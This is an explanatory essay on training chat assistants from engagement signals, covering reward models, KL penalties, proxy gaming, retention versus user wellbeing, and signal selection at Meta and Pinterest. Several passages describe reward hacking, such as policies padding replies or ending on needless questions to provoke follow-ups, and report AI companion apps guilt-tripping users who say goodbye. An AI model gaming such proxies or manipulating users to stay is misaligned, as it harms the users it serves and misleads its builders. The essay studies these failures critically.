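# Learning preferences from noisy engagement signals without rewarding proxy gaming

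## What engagement data is and how models learn from it

Engagement data records what people do while using a product, such as how long a reply stays on their screen, whether they answer it, copy it or react to it, and whether they open the product again the next day. Recommender systems have long learned from such records. Companies that run chat assistants now also use them to judge new versions of a model and sometimes to train it. Part of the appeal is that paid annotators, the usual alternative, follow the developer's guidelines and may not share the priorities of everyday users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an account of such training at Meta. Users also produce millions of actions without being asked. But hardly any of those actions is a judgement. Someone who closes a chat window is not rating the last reply. Builders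 who treat these actions as evidence of preference, usually called *implicit feedback*, are making an inference that can be wrong.

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The log records that the reply stayed on screen for 40 seconds before the user did anything else, which the product counts as reading time. The user then sent another message and came back the next day. What can the developers conclude about the reply?

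We can infer very little from the 40 seconds. The user may have read carefully, struggled with a muddled paragraph, or gone to the spreadsheet to try the formula.

The new message is more informative, provided somebody reads it and doesn't just count it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted follow-up messages in public chatbot logs into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains the fix, or asks for something the reply left out. They hand-labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly came to test models, 43 of 74 did. The sample is small, and the LMSYS share is probably too high because those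 conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Complaints were frequent in later messages and praise was rare, so a team that scored every new message as a success on data like this would count many corrections as successes.

Even an explicit complaint may reflect the user's particular needs more than a flaw in the reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. They had a language model judge which complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question. It judged that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its verdicts in a sample. The complaints still helped a strong model revise the criticised replies. It resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it saw the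 complaint and in 70% when it didn't. However, an automatic judge decided whether each issue was resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations.

The next-day return is the signal least connected to the reply. The user may have come back because the formula worked and they now trust the assistant, because it broke overnight, or because they had an unrelated letter to write. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention, and signals unconnected to particular replies, can be much harder to model than a reaction to a message.

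### Goal, outcome and training signal

People use the one word "engagement" for several things, and much confusion follows from that. Three quantities need separate names.

The *intended goal* is what the builders want for the user, which here is a formula that works and, ideally, an understanding of why it works. Logs don't record this goal. The *outcome* is what the builders measure when they test a new version on real users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to the current or the changed version. A common choice is retention, the share of users who are active again after a stated interval. The *training signal* is what the model learns from for each reply, such as a follow-up message, a thumbs-up, or 40 seconds of reading, and it has to be available for a large number of replies. The outcome and the training signal are both proxies, measurable quantities that builders use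 in place of the goal.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes work on AI characters in Meta's social apps, illustrates the distinction between signals, outcomes and goals. One of its signals is whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Its outcomes are engagement breadth (how much of a one-week test the average user is active in) and engagement depth (the average amount of activity among users who were active at all). It defines the goal as improving breadth and depth. The goal and the outcomes are therefore the same by definition, and A/B tests on those metrics cannot settle whether people who chat more are better off for it.

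In the spreadsheet case, the signal, the outcome and the goal can each change while the other two stay the same. If the assistant ends every reply by offering to explain a further step, more users will write again, but no more formulas will work and nobody will have a new reason to return the next day, so only the signal changes. If the assistant instead promises a new spreadsheet tip every morning, more people will open the app the next day, glance at the tip and leave. This changes the outcome, but not the quality of help with formulas or the rate of follow-up messages. If a new version stops making a rounding error that users never noticed, the assistant gets closer to the goal, but the logs don't reflect it. Han and colleagues found a problem of this last kind in their reward model, which they had trained on heart reactions and which was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual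 ones.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In standard preference learning, a person sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

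To turn many such choices into scores, builders commonly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a number r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that A wins a comparison is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction because the formula uses only their difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

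The *reward model* is a language model that outputs such a score instead of text. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the person chose A in the example, this loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and the adjustment narrows the gap between the scores. If half the users want a bare fix and the other half want a full explanation, and both preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting scores for the two replies are equal, just as they would be if no user had a preference.

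The reward model can now grade replies that no person has ever seen, and the builders use it to train the *policy*, the field's name for the model that writes the replies. The policy answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this can end in nonsense text that happens to score well. According to Lambert, the most popular restraint as of 2026 is a penalty on distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. In place of the plain score, the algorithm maximises

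r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The bracket is large when the policy has become fond of a reply that the reference model would seldom write. Its average over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and hence the name *KL penalty*.

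The mathematics has a neat solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β): the old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on β. Let the reference model write A and B about equally often, and let it write a third reply, C, once in a million times. C is a poor reply with some oddity that the reward model overrates, so that r(C) = 3.5. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time, B 27%, and C about 11 times in a million. With β = 0.1 it writes C 99.9% of the time. (Real training stops short of the ideal, and a policy that never happens to produce C can't learn to favour it. The pull is in that direction all the same.)

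Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against one reward model and checked them with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true goal. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the score on the first model but did not measurably raise the score on the gold model, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. This suggests that the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does little to improve performance on the true goal at a given distance.

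### Predicting an action instead of a preference

Engagement logs seldom contain comparisons, because a user sees one reply and either acts or doesn't. So builders often train a classifier to estimate the probability of one particular action, given the conversation and the reply. Han and colleagues built one for the heart reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labelled a reply 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not.

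This classifier resembles a preference model and plays the same part in training, but it estimates a probability (such as a 0.1% chance that a reply gets a heart), while a preference model only ranks replies. That probability depends on how the builders assembled the training data. Roughly one message in a thousand received a heart in production, and the Meta team raised that share to one in ten for training, which multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. Without a correction for this change, the raw output can still be used to rank replies, but it greatly overestimates the chance of a heart.

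A comparison also holds the user and the prompt fixed, so only the reply differs. The classifier's examples come from different people in different moods at different points in a conversation. Hearts in the Meta data clustered in emotional conversations and often came at the end of a chat, so the classifier could learn that farewells go with hearts. That correlation exists in the logs, but it doesn't show that adding a farewell to an answer about spreadsheets makes the answer better.

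A 0 is also far weaker evidence than a lost comparison, because an annotator who picked A over B looked at B, while most users who gave no heart had probably never considered giving one.

Nie and colleagues gave user signals a secondary role because they were noisy. Their main reward came from a preference model that learned from comparisons by trained annotators, whose quality they could control. Of the five user-signal classifiers they list, they kept only those for continuing the conversation and for the thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. This approach is sensible, but it brings back the problem that drew companies to engagement data, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they themselves found them.

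### Why a good correlation makes a bad target

*Proxy gaming*, also known as reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal. It does not require intent, as reply C in the example above shows. That case needed only a scoring error and an algorithm that favours high scores.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal definition of reward hacking that explains why sensible people keep choosing proxies that fail. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates with the goal over the situations that some base policy, such as the current model, produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because it excludes a model that games the proxy a little but still does better on the goal than before. The definition improves on an earlier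 one, under which a proxy was safe only if it equalled the goal up to scaling, a condition that hardly any real measure meets.

Their traffic simulation illustrates the mechanism. A few self-driving cars move among human drivers, the goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars are optimised for average speed, they learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, and average speed rises even though the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so the data that made speed look like a good proxy contained almost no information about the effects of doing so.

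The same holds for any proxy under optimisation pressure. A correlation is an average over the cases that occurred, but optimisation moves towards whatever scores highest, including cases where the proxy overstates the goal. Among ordinary replies to ordinary questions, a follow-up message might well be a fair sign of interest. Once a policy trains on follow-up messages as a reward, replies that provoke them by other means, such as an incomplete answer or a needless question, become more common, and the old correlation no longer describes the new replies. Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the model may do well on new examples too, but the task differs slightly from the intended one.

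Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how much training on a proxy hurt the true goal. On their scale for the traffic goal, where higher is better, the human-like base policy scored −2.28 and the policy trained on speed alone scored −57.38. In a language-model experiment, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the goal. Training without a penalty lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The 16.81 is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best of several penalty strengths using the goal itself, which a product team cannot observe.

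### The working loop

In practice, all of this runs as a cycle. A deployed model produces logs, and the builders clean them by removing private and unsafe material, near-duplicates, and as much variation unrelated to preference as they can. They turn the rest into labels, which are either comparisons between replies or records of a single action, and fit a reward model to them. They train the policy against that model, with a KL penalty or some other restraint, and test the result live against the current version. They then look at where the reward model's scores disagreed with the live outcome and change the data, the labels or the limits on training. They also collect new logs from the new model, because the old logs describe replies that the product no longer gives. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model in this way. Of the eight they released to the public, seven improved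 engagement in week-long A/B tests. The reward model had rated the other one unusually highly, and after it failed they set a limit on how highly the reward model could rate a new version.

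## How retention can differ from what users want

A company could count every return to its app without error and still be wrong about what its users want, because people sometimes do things they would rather not do. Retention still has a decent argument behind it as an outcome metric, since people can drop an app whenever they like and those who keep coming back presumably get something out of it.

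### Wanting to stop and carrying on

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The paper assumes that the platform, like the host, wants only to make people happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from chasing advertising revenue.

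Kleinberg and his co-authors model a user's decisions as split between an impulsive process, System 1, which reacts to the item just consumed, and a reflective one, System 2, which looks ahead and weighs the platform against other activities. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos or posts, and for each one gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Items have an average value v while the user still wants more and no value once the user has had enough. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p, the *moreishness* of the content, of triggering System 1, and then the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

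On average the user wants 1/(1−q) items. The last of these may set off an impulsive run, which averages 1/(1−p) items if we count the one that started it. With p = 0.5 the run is two items long. With p = 0.9 it is ten, and the user wanted only one of them. So the averages for a whole session are

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net value = (v − W)/(1−q) − W · p/(1−p).

The term p/(1−p) lengthens the session and reduces the net value. If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items and gains 2 from each.

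| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value of a visit | Does the user return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | yes |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | yes |
| 0.92 | 16.5, if the user came | −1.5 | no |

In an A/B test on session length, p = 0.9 would beat p = 0 by nearly three to one, even though the user has lost nine tenths of the value. Just above p = 0.9, a visit becomes worse than staying away, and the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the net value reaches zero.

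Retention is a better measure than session length here because System 2 decides whether to open the app at all. But it is coarse. In the table, the user returns just as reliably for a visit worth 1 as for a visit worth 10. Real users have different alternatives to the app, so they would leave at different points and retention would fall more gradually. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking for longer sessions combined with fewer visitors. In the terms Nie and colleagues use at Meta, this is rising depth with falling breadth. Even this pattern depends on users correctly predicting what a visit will be worth to them, as the model assumes they do. If people need several regretted evenings to find out, a one-week test may end too early.

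Sessions can also grow longer without impulsive use. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Suppose p = 0, the user wants ten items instead of five, and each is worth 1.5 instead of 3. The session doubles in length and its net value halves, from 10 to 5. This may well be the more common failure for a chat assistant. Someone who needs six exchanges to get a working spreadsheet formula continues because they still want the formula, not on impulse.

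Moreishness isn't always bad. If more tempting items are also somewhat better, say v = 3 + p, the user does best at p ≈ 0.55, with sessions of about six items and a net value of 11.5. Sessions are longest at p ≈ 0.94, with about 20 items, but their net value is zero. Removing everything tempting would also leave the user worse off than at p ≈ 0.55, though by less than maximizing session length would. A team can't tell from session lengths alone how much users benefit. A session of 14 items is worth 1 to the user in the table, but it would be worth 28 if p were 0 and the user had wanted all 14.

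### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a user either always returns or never does. In their model, the rate of visits rises and falls with the user's past experience, and they propose inferring what each user values from the timing of visits. Their intuition is that a tempting session affects whether people return only briefly, while a useful session has a lasting effect.

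The mathematical tool is a Hawkes process, a random sequence of events in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user arrives at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁(s) · β₁ · e^(−β₁(t−s)) + a₂(s) · β₂ · e^(−β₂(t−s)) ],

where the sum runs over all earlier visits s. The baseline rate is μ. Each visit triggers on average a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through utility, and these effects fade at the speeds β₁ and β₂. The size of a₁ and a₂ depends on how well the items in that session match two lists of numbers, one describing what tempts this user and the other what benefits them. Fitting the formula to a visit history yields both lists, and the platform can then rank items by benefit alone.

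The simulations in the paper mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If the unit of time is a day and a session has a₁ = a₂ = 0.25, impulse at first adds four times as much to the arrival rate as utility does. Their contributions are equal after about 11 hours, and after a full day utility adds five times as much as impulse. A return the next day is therefore better evidence of utility than a return within the hour.

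Two products can have the same retention even if people return to one mainly on impulse and to the other mainly because it is useful. In a Hawkes process with constant a₁ (the effect of impulse) and a₂ (the effect of usefulness), the long-run average rate of visits is μ/(1 − a₁ − a₂). With μ = 0.3, a product with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1 gets 0.6 visits a day, and so does a product with the two numbers swapped. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily active users by making sessions moreish enough to keep triggering the next visit.

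Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will pin down both components, provided that they fade at different speeds and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user came before. The second condition is awkward for chat assistants, where people often pick up yesterday's conversation. The proof also only separates a fast component from a slow one, and calling the slow one "utility" assumes that lasting returns are reflective. That seems reasonable for clickbait but much less so for habits, which also fade slowly. Someone who opens a companion app every night out of loneliness, keeps up a daily streak, or has two years of notes stored in a product feels a durable pull that the formula would credit to utility. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model and concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They argue that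 the method should at least point in a better direction than clicks and watch time, because other studies have found that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated.

The tests used only synthetic data generated from the same model. Ranking by estimated benefit reached the highest utility possible in that setup, while ranking by benefit and temptation together reached roughly half of it, even when the two were only mildly opposed. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate what tempted the simulated user from what benefited them. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user, which would take a real person 280 years to produce by opening an app ten times a day. The paper suggests pooling users who behave alike. The calculation works when its assumptions are true, but nobody has yet checked them on a live product in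 this way.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a related model in which the rate of engagement rises when the content is useful enough, but extended use reduces the user's interest. A long session today can therefore reduce later visits, which gives even a purely commercial platform a reason to limit long sessions.

### When the best outcome is a closed app

Whether a company should want a user to stay depends on what the user would do otherwise. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give every option an *enrichment*, which is its real worth to the user, and a *temptation*, which is its immediate pull. From the recommended items and one outside option, the user picks the one with the highest weighted sum of enrichment and temptation. The example below uses invented numbers, with weights of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation.

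| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Scrolling on the phone | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Staring at the seat in front on a flight | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |

At home, a user offered only the documentary leaves the platform for their phone, so recommending the thriller is better and gives the user a value of 6 instead of 1. On a long flight, recommending the documentary is much better, but only if the platform doesn't offer the thriller beside it. One of the three researchers kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and later watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

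The student with an exam would choose either film over studying, so it is best to recommend nothing. A retention metric would count that as a failure. Anwar and colleagues prove which recommendations are best when the platform knows every user's alternatives, but no platform has this information. In practice, they estimate enrichment from ratings and choices, assuming that people give it more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. They report better results than rival methods in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They also say the model suits film and video services better than social feeds, where people consume an item almost as soon as it appears.

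Users might be able to correct the system by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025) models what this would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, impulse determines for how long, and the algorithm maximises engagement time. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a more useful one for four. If the user accepts both, the algorithm will keep showing the tempting one. For the useful item to produce more engagement time on average, the user has to refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time, since accepting it 40% of the time would also average four minutes. With each refusal, the user also gives up whatever smaller benefit the tempting item had.

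Steering an algorithm toward one's own interests is worth the effort only for users who plan far enough ahead. Shirali calls the shortest sufficient planning horizon the *burden* of alignment, and users below it end up serving the algorithm's objective. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies lengthen the conversation and delay progress. A small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click on a button that brings no benefit, can shorten the required horizon considerably. The result is theoretical and assumes an algorithm that responds optimally to its users' strategies, but it gives builders a reason not to assume that users who don't resist are content.

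### Evidence from feeds and companion apps

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets together in random order.

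Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations). Across all topics, the algorithm's selection made people feel more anger, sadness and anxiety, and also more happiness. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the overall metric rose even though users felt worse served on political tweets. The effects are modest, though, and the survey made people consider tweets they might have scrolled past. It also captured a single moment, so it can't show what months of such a feed would do.

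A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, instead of their wishes. It then measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts they followed and which of those posts the algorithm favoured. Users' own values correlated positively with the values in those accounts' posts (0.30) but negatively with the values the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

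Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went on average to posts that didn't, and X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the algorithm will show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible, but the data are thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which implies only about 65 of the 961 labelled engagement events in the analysis. Some people also enjoy arguing, so they may have welcomed posts that clashed with their values. Neither audit measured whether people came back, so both are better evidence about engagement ranking than about retention.

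Companion apps give a more direct view of what happens once a user has decided to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, with a GPT model playing the user. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said goodbye, for example by saying it was time to head out. The researchers collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

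In Kleinberg's model, the user's decision to leave comes from System 2, and the reply appeals to System 1. Any further message from the user would count as engagement, and returning the next day out of guilt would count as retention. A program played the user here, so these 1,200 responses show what the apps do, not how people react. They also don't show why the apps behave this way. The companies may have trained for engagement, or the companions may just be imitating clingy characters in their training text.

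### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, and some of their reasons apply here. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. The unwatched DVD, for example, was a stated preference that didn't predict behaviour. People also give up time to use a product, while answering a survey requires no such sacrifice.

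Users' reflective answers are not always wiser than their engagement, either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each participant by what the participant said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about as common as before. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been hardly any civil ones from opponents, but the result is still a reason to doubt that surveys bring out people's better selves.

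Treating System 2's preferences as the user's real ones can also be criticized as paternalistic. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume this in their model, which is fine there. A company that assumes it is deciding for millions of adults that they don't truly want an evening of celebrity gossip. If someone wishes at noon for less gossip but watches it at night, both preferences are theirs, and it isn't obvious why the company's staff should get to favor the first. The staff may also mistake their own tastes for the user's wellbeing.

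This objection is strong against a company that substitutes its judgement for the user's, but much weaker against one that asks users and acts on the answer. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since it favours the night-time opinion without the company asking the user. A company can also help while leaving the choice with the user, for example through optional break reminders, a setting for short answers, or the kind of button that Shirali describes. The conflict may also be rarer than the theory suggests. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. The hard cases are those where more people return but think worse of the product afterwards. In those cases, the later opinion should normally count for more, provided that the company asked a fair question.

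### Writing the goal down

A usable goal needs a stated aim, an outcome metric, and a way to check whether the metric reflects that aim. For the spreadsheet assistant, the aim might be that users get a formula that works, understand it well enough to adapt it, and spend no longer on it than they want to. The metric might be seven-day retention. To check it, the company could survey a random sample of everyone who used the assistant a week earlier and ask whether the formula worked and whether they would rather have spent less time on it.

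A delayed survey has to include people who never came back, or it will miss those who quit in disgust. The delay gives users time to find out that a formula doesn't work, and lets the appeal of a pleasant reply fade. Survey answers can also be used for training, but then the check needs separate questions or separate people, because the model may learn to game the survey too.

The builders should decide in advance what they will do when the two measures disagree. If retention rises and the survey gets worse, the new version may have become harder to stop using or slower at solving problems, and the builders should hold it back until they know which. If retention falls and the survey improves, some users may have learned to write their own formulas. That is a success by the stated aim, and it's much easier to agree on this before seeing the results.

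Surveys yield far less data than logs. A company needs a little over 8,000 answers for each version to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a fall from 70% to 68% in the share of users whose formula worked. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out how far to trust the engagement data, and using the engagement data for routine optimisation. One method is to compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, their formulas imply that the average value of a visit peaks at about nine items and turns negative from 22 items on. A company that found such a curve in its survey results could conclude that its content is good and that people have trouble stopping.

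Another method is to ask people how much time they want to spend on an app and compare that with how much they actually spend. The gap is a useful warning of moreishness, but it is a poor target because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

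## Choosing which signals to learn from

Retention is known too late to guide most decisions about a model, and it doesn't show which of the 40 replies a user got in a week helped. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty at Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Teams therefore train on earlier signals tied to a particular reply or recommendation.

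| Signal | How common | How soon | What it may mean | How easily a model can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Every reply on screen | Seconds | Interest, confusion, a long reply, an absent user | Very easily, by writing more |
| Continuation | Known for every reply | Seconds to minutes | Interest, a correction, an unsolved problem | Very easily, by ending on a question or leaving something out |
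| Reactions | Rare | Seconds to minutes | Approval, thanks, a goodbye | Easily, with warmth or flattery |
| Copies | Depends on the task | Seconds to minutes | The user wants the text, perhaps only to check it | Fairly easily, by offering more ready-to-paste text |
| Regenerations (asking for a new version) | Occasional | Seconds | Dissatisfaction, or curiosity about alternatives | Here the aim is fewer, and a confident tone may be enough |
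| Kept edits | Only in tools that edit text or code | Minutes to weeks | The edit was good, or nobody checked it | Less easily, though tiny, safe edits survive best |
| Surveys | Only people who are asked and answer | Seconds to weeks | A judgement, coloured by mood and wording | Less easily, if the question comes after the user has tried the answer |
| Returns | Every user, once per interval | A day to weeks | Usefulness, habit, a new need | Hard with one reply, easy with reminders and streaks |

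The last column is a judgement about what a model would have to change, not a measurement. The frequency data are also incomplete. *MemoryBench*, a 2025 benchmark for models that learn from feedback, relies on earlier findings that 6.5% of users give explicit feedback, with 86 likes for every 14 dislikes. The 6.5% is a share of users, so it doesn't conflict with the much lower rate of hearts per message at Meta. For tasks with long outputs, the benchmark simply assumes four copies for every like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as a sign of approval but acknowledges that some are misclicks. Continuation is even harder to interpret, since longer conversations can reflect inefficiency or a struggling user, as *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) notes.

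The abundant signals contain some information about preference. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid crowd workers to question two chat models side by side and choose the better reply, while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, where they looked. Reward models given only the text picked the preferred reply about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model that also used the mouse and gaze records reached 64%, and the mouse contributed more than the gaze. The 64% is probably a little high because the researchers chose the most useful features using all their data, including the test data. Unlike ordinary users, the workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation.

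### Meta's three-part test

Han and colleagues look for three properties in a signal before they train on it. It should be frequent enough to supply plenty of data, correlate with long-term use of the product, and be clearly positive or negative. They admit that the choice often starts with "vibes". Continuation is more than frequent enough, but it isn't clearly positive or negative. Hearts are clearly positive, and although they are rare, a product as large as Meta AI collects enough of them.

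To check the second requirement, they calculated the share of replies on each user's first day that received a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They used logistic regression to relate these shares to whether the user was active between days 8 and 14. The regression controlled for factors including how many prompts the user had sent and how often they had generated images on the first day.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Meta didn't publish its retention rate, but if it were 30%, the odds of retention would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. A ten-point rise in the share of replies with a heart would multiply those odds by 1.08, giving 0.463, which corresponds to a retention rate of 0.463/1.463, or 31.6%.

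| First-day signal, ten points higher | Odds multiplied by | Retention, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

For a user who got ten replies, giving one heart instead of none raises the share of replies with a heart by ten percentage points. Across the whole product, a ten-point rise would be enormous, because the average share is about 0.1%. If a new model doubled that average to 0.2%, and the association with retention were entirely causal, the same formula would predict only about 160 more retained users per million.

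The association is probably not entirely causal. People who give hearts may already like the product, or may have come for companionship and would have returned the next evening anyway. Controlling for the number of prompts doesn't remove these differences. Training a model to attract hearts from everyone won't make a user with one spreadsheet problem want to chat every night.

The evidence for preferring hearts over thumbs-up is also weak. Han and colleagues mark each ratio as statistically significant but give no margins of error, so we can't tell whether 1.08 and 1.05 really differ. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, treat whether a model can predict hearts as a separate link in the chain from user behaviour to experimental results.

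The test has no requirement about how easily a model can raise the signal, and I'd count that as its main omission.

How easily a signal can be raised matters because a signal can meet all three requirements and still reward the wrong reply. Nie and colleagues observed that users of Meta's AI characters often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an earlier clarifying question. Their thumbs-up model therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. They concluded that signals like this were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

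### Pinterest's screening of browsing behaviour

Wang and colleagues started from many more candidates, roughly a thousand combinations built from 174 basic measures such as saves, clicks and searches. They looked for actions on a single day that preceded a lasting change in how often a person used Pinterest. Everyone in the analysis had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks. The team counted a success if the person was then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, which happened in about 4% of cases.

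A candidate signal had to be related to later returns, be visible during the session or shortly after it, and improve prediction even when the model already included similar signals. On held-out data, the prediction model reached an AUC of 0.65–0.70, which means it would correctly rank a person who became a regular user above one who didn't 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to suggest candidates for live tests, but far too weak for the prediction to replace measuring retention.

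Several signals' correlations with later use changed sign when the team controlled for how many Pins each person had seen. Clicks on Pins and light interaction with many topics were associated with more later use before this adjustment and less after it. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen. Each cell gives the number who became regular users.

| | Fewer than 20 clicks | 20 clicks or more |
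|---|---|---|
| Saw 100 Pins | 27 of 900 (3%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Saw 500 Pins | 10 of 100 (10%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Everyone | 37 of 1,000 (3.7%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |

Frequent clickers are twice as likely to become regular users as people who click less, but they are less likely to when we compare people who saw the same number of Pins. Someone with a free hour sees more Pins, clicks on more of them, and is also more likely to come back, so total clicks mostly reflect how much free time people have. A model trained to increase clicks would therefore be optimizing the wrong signal.

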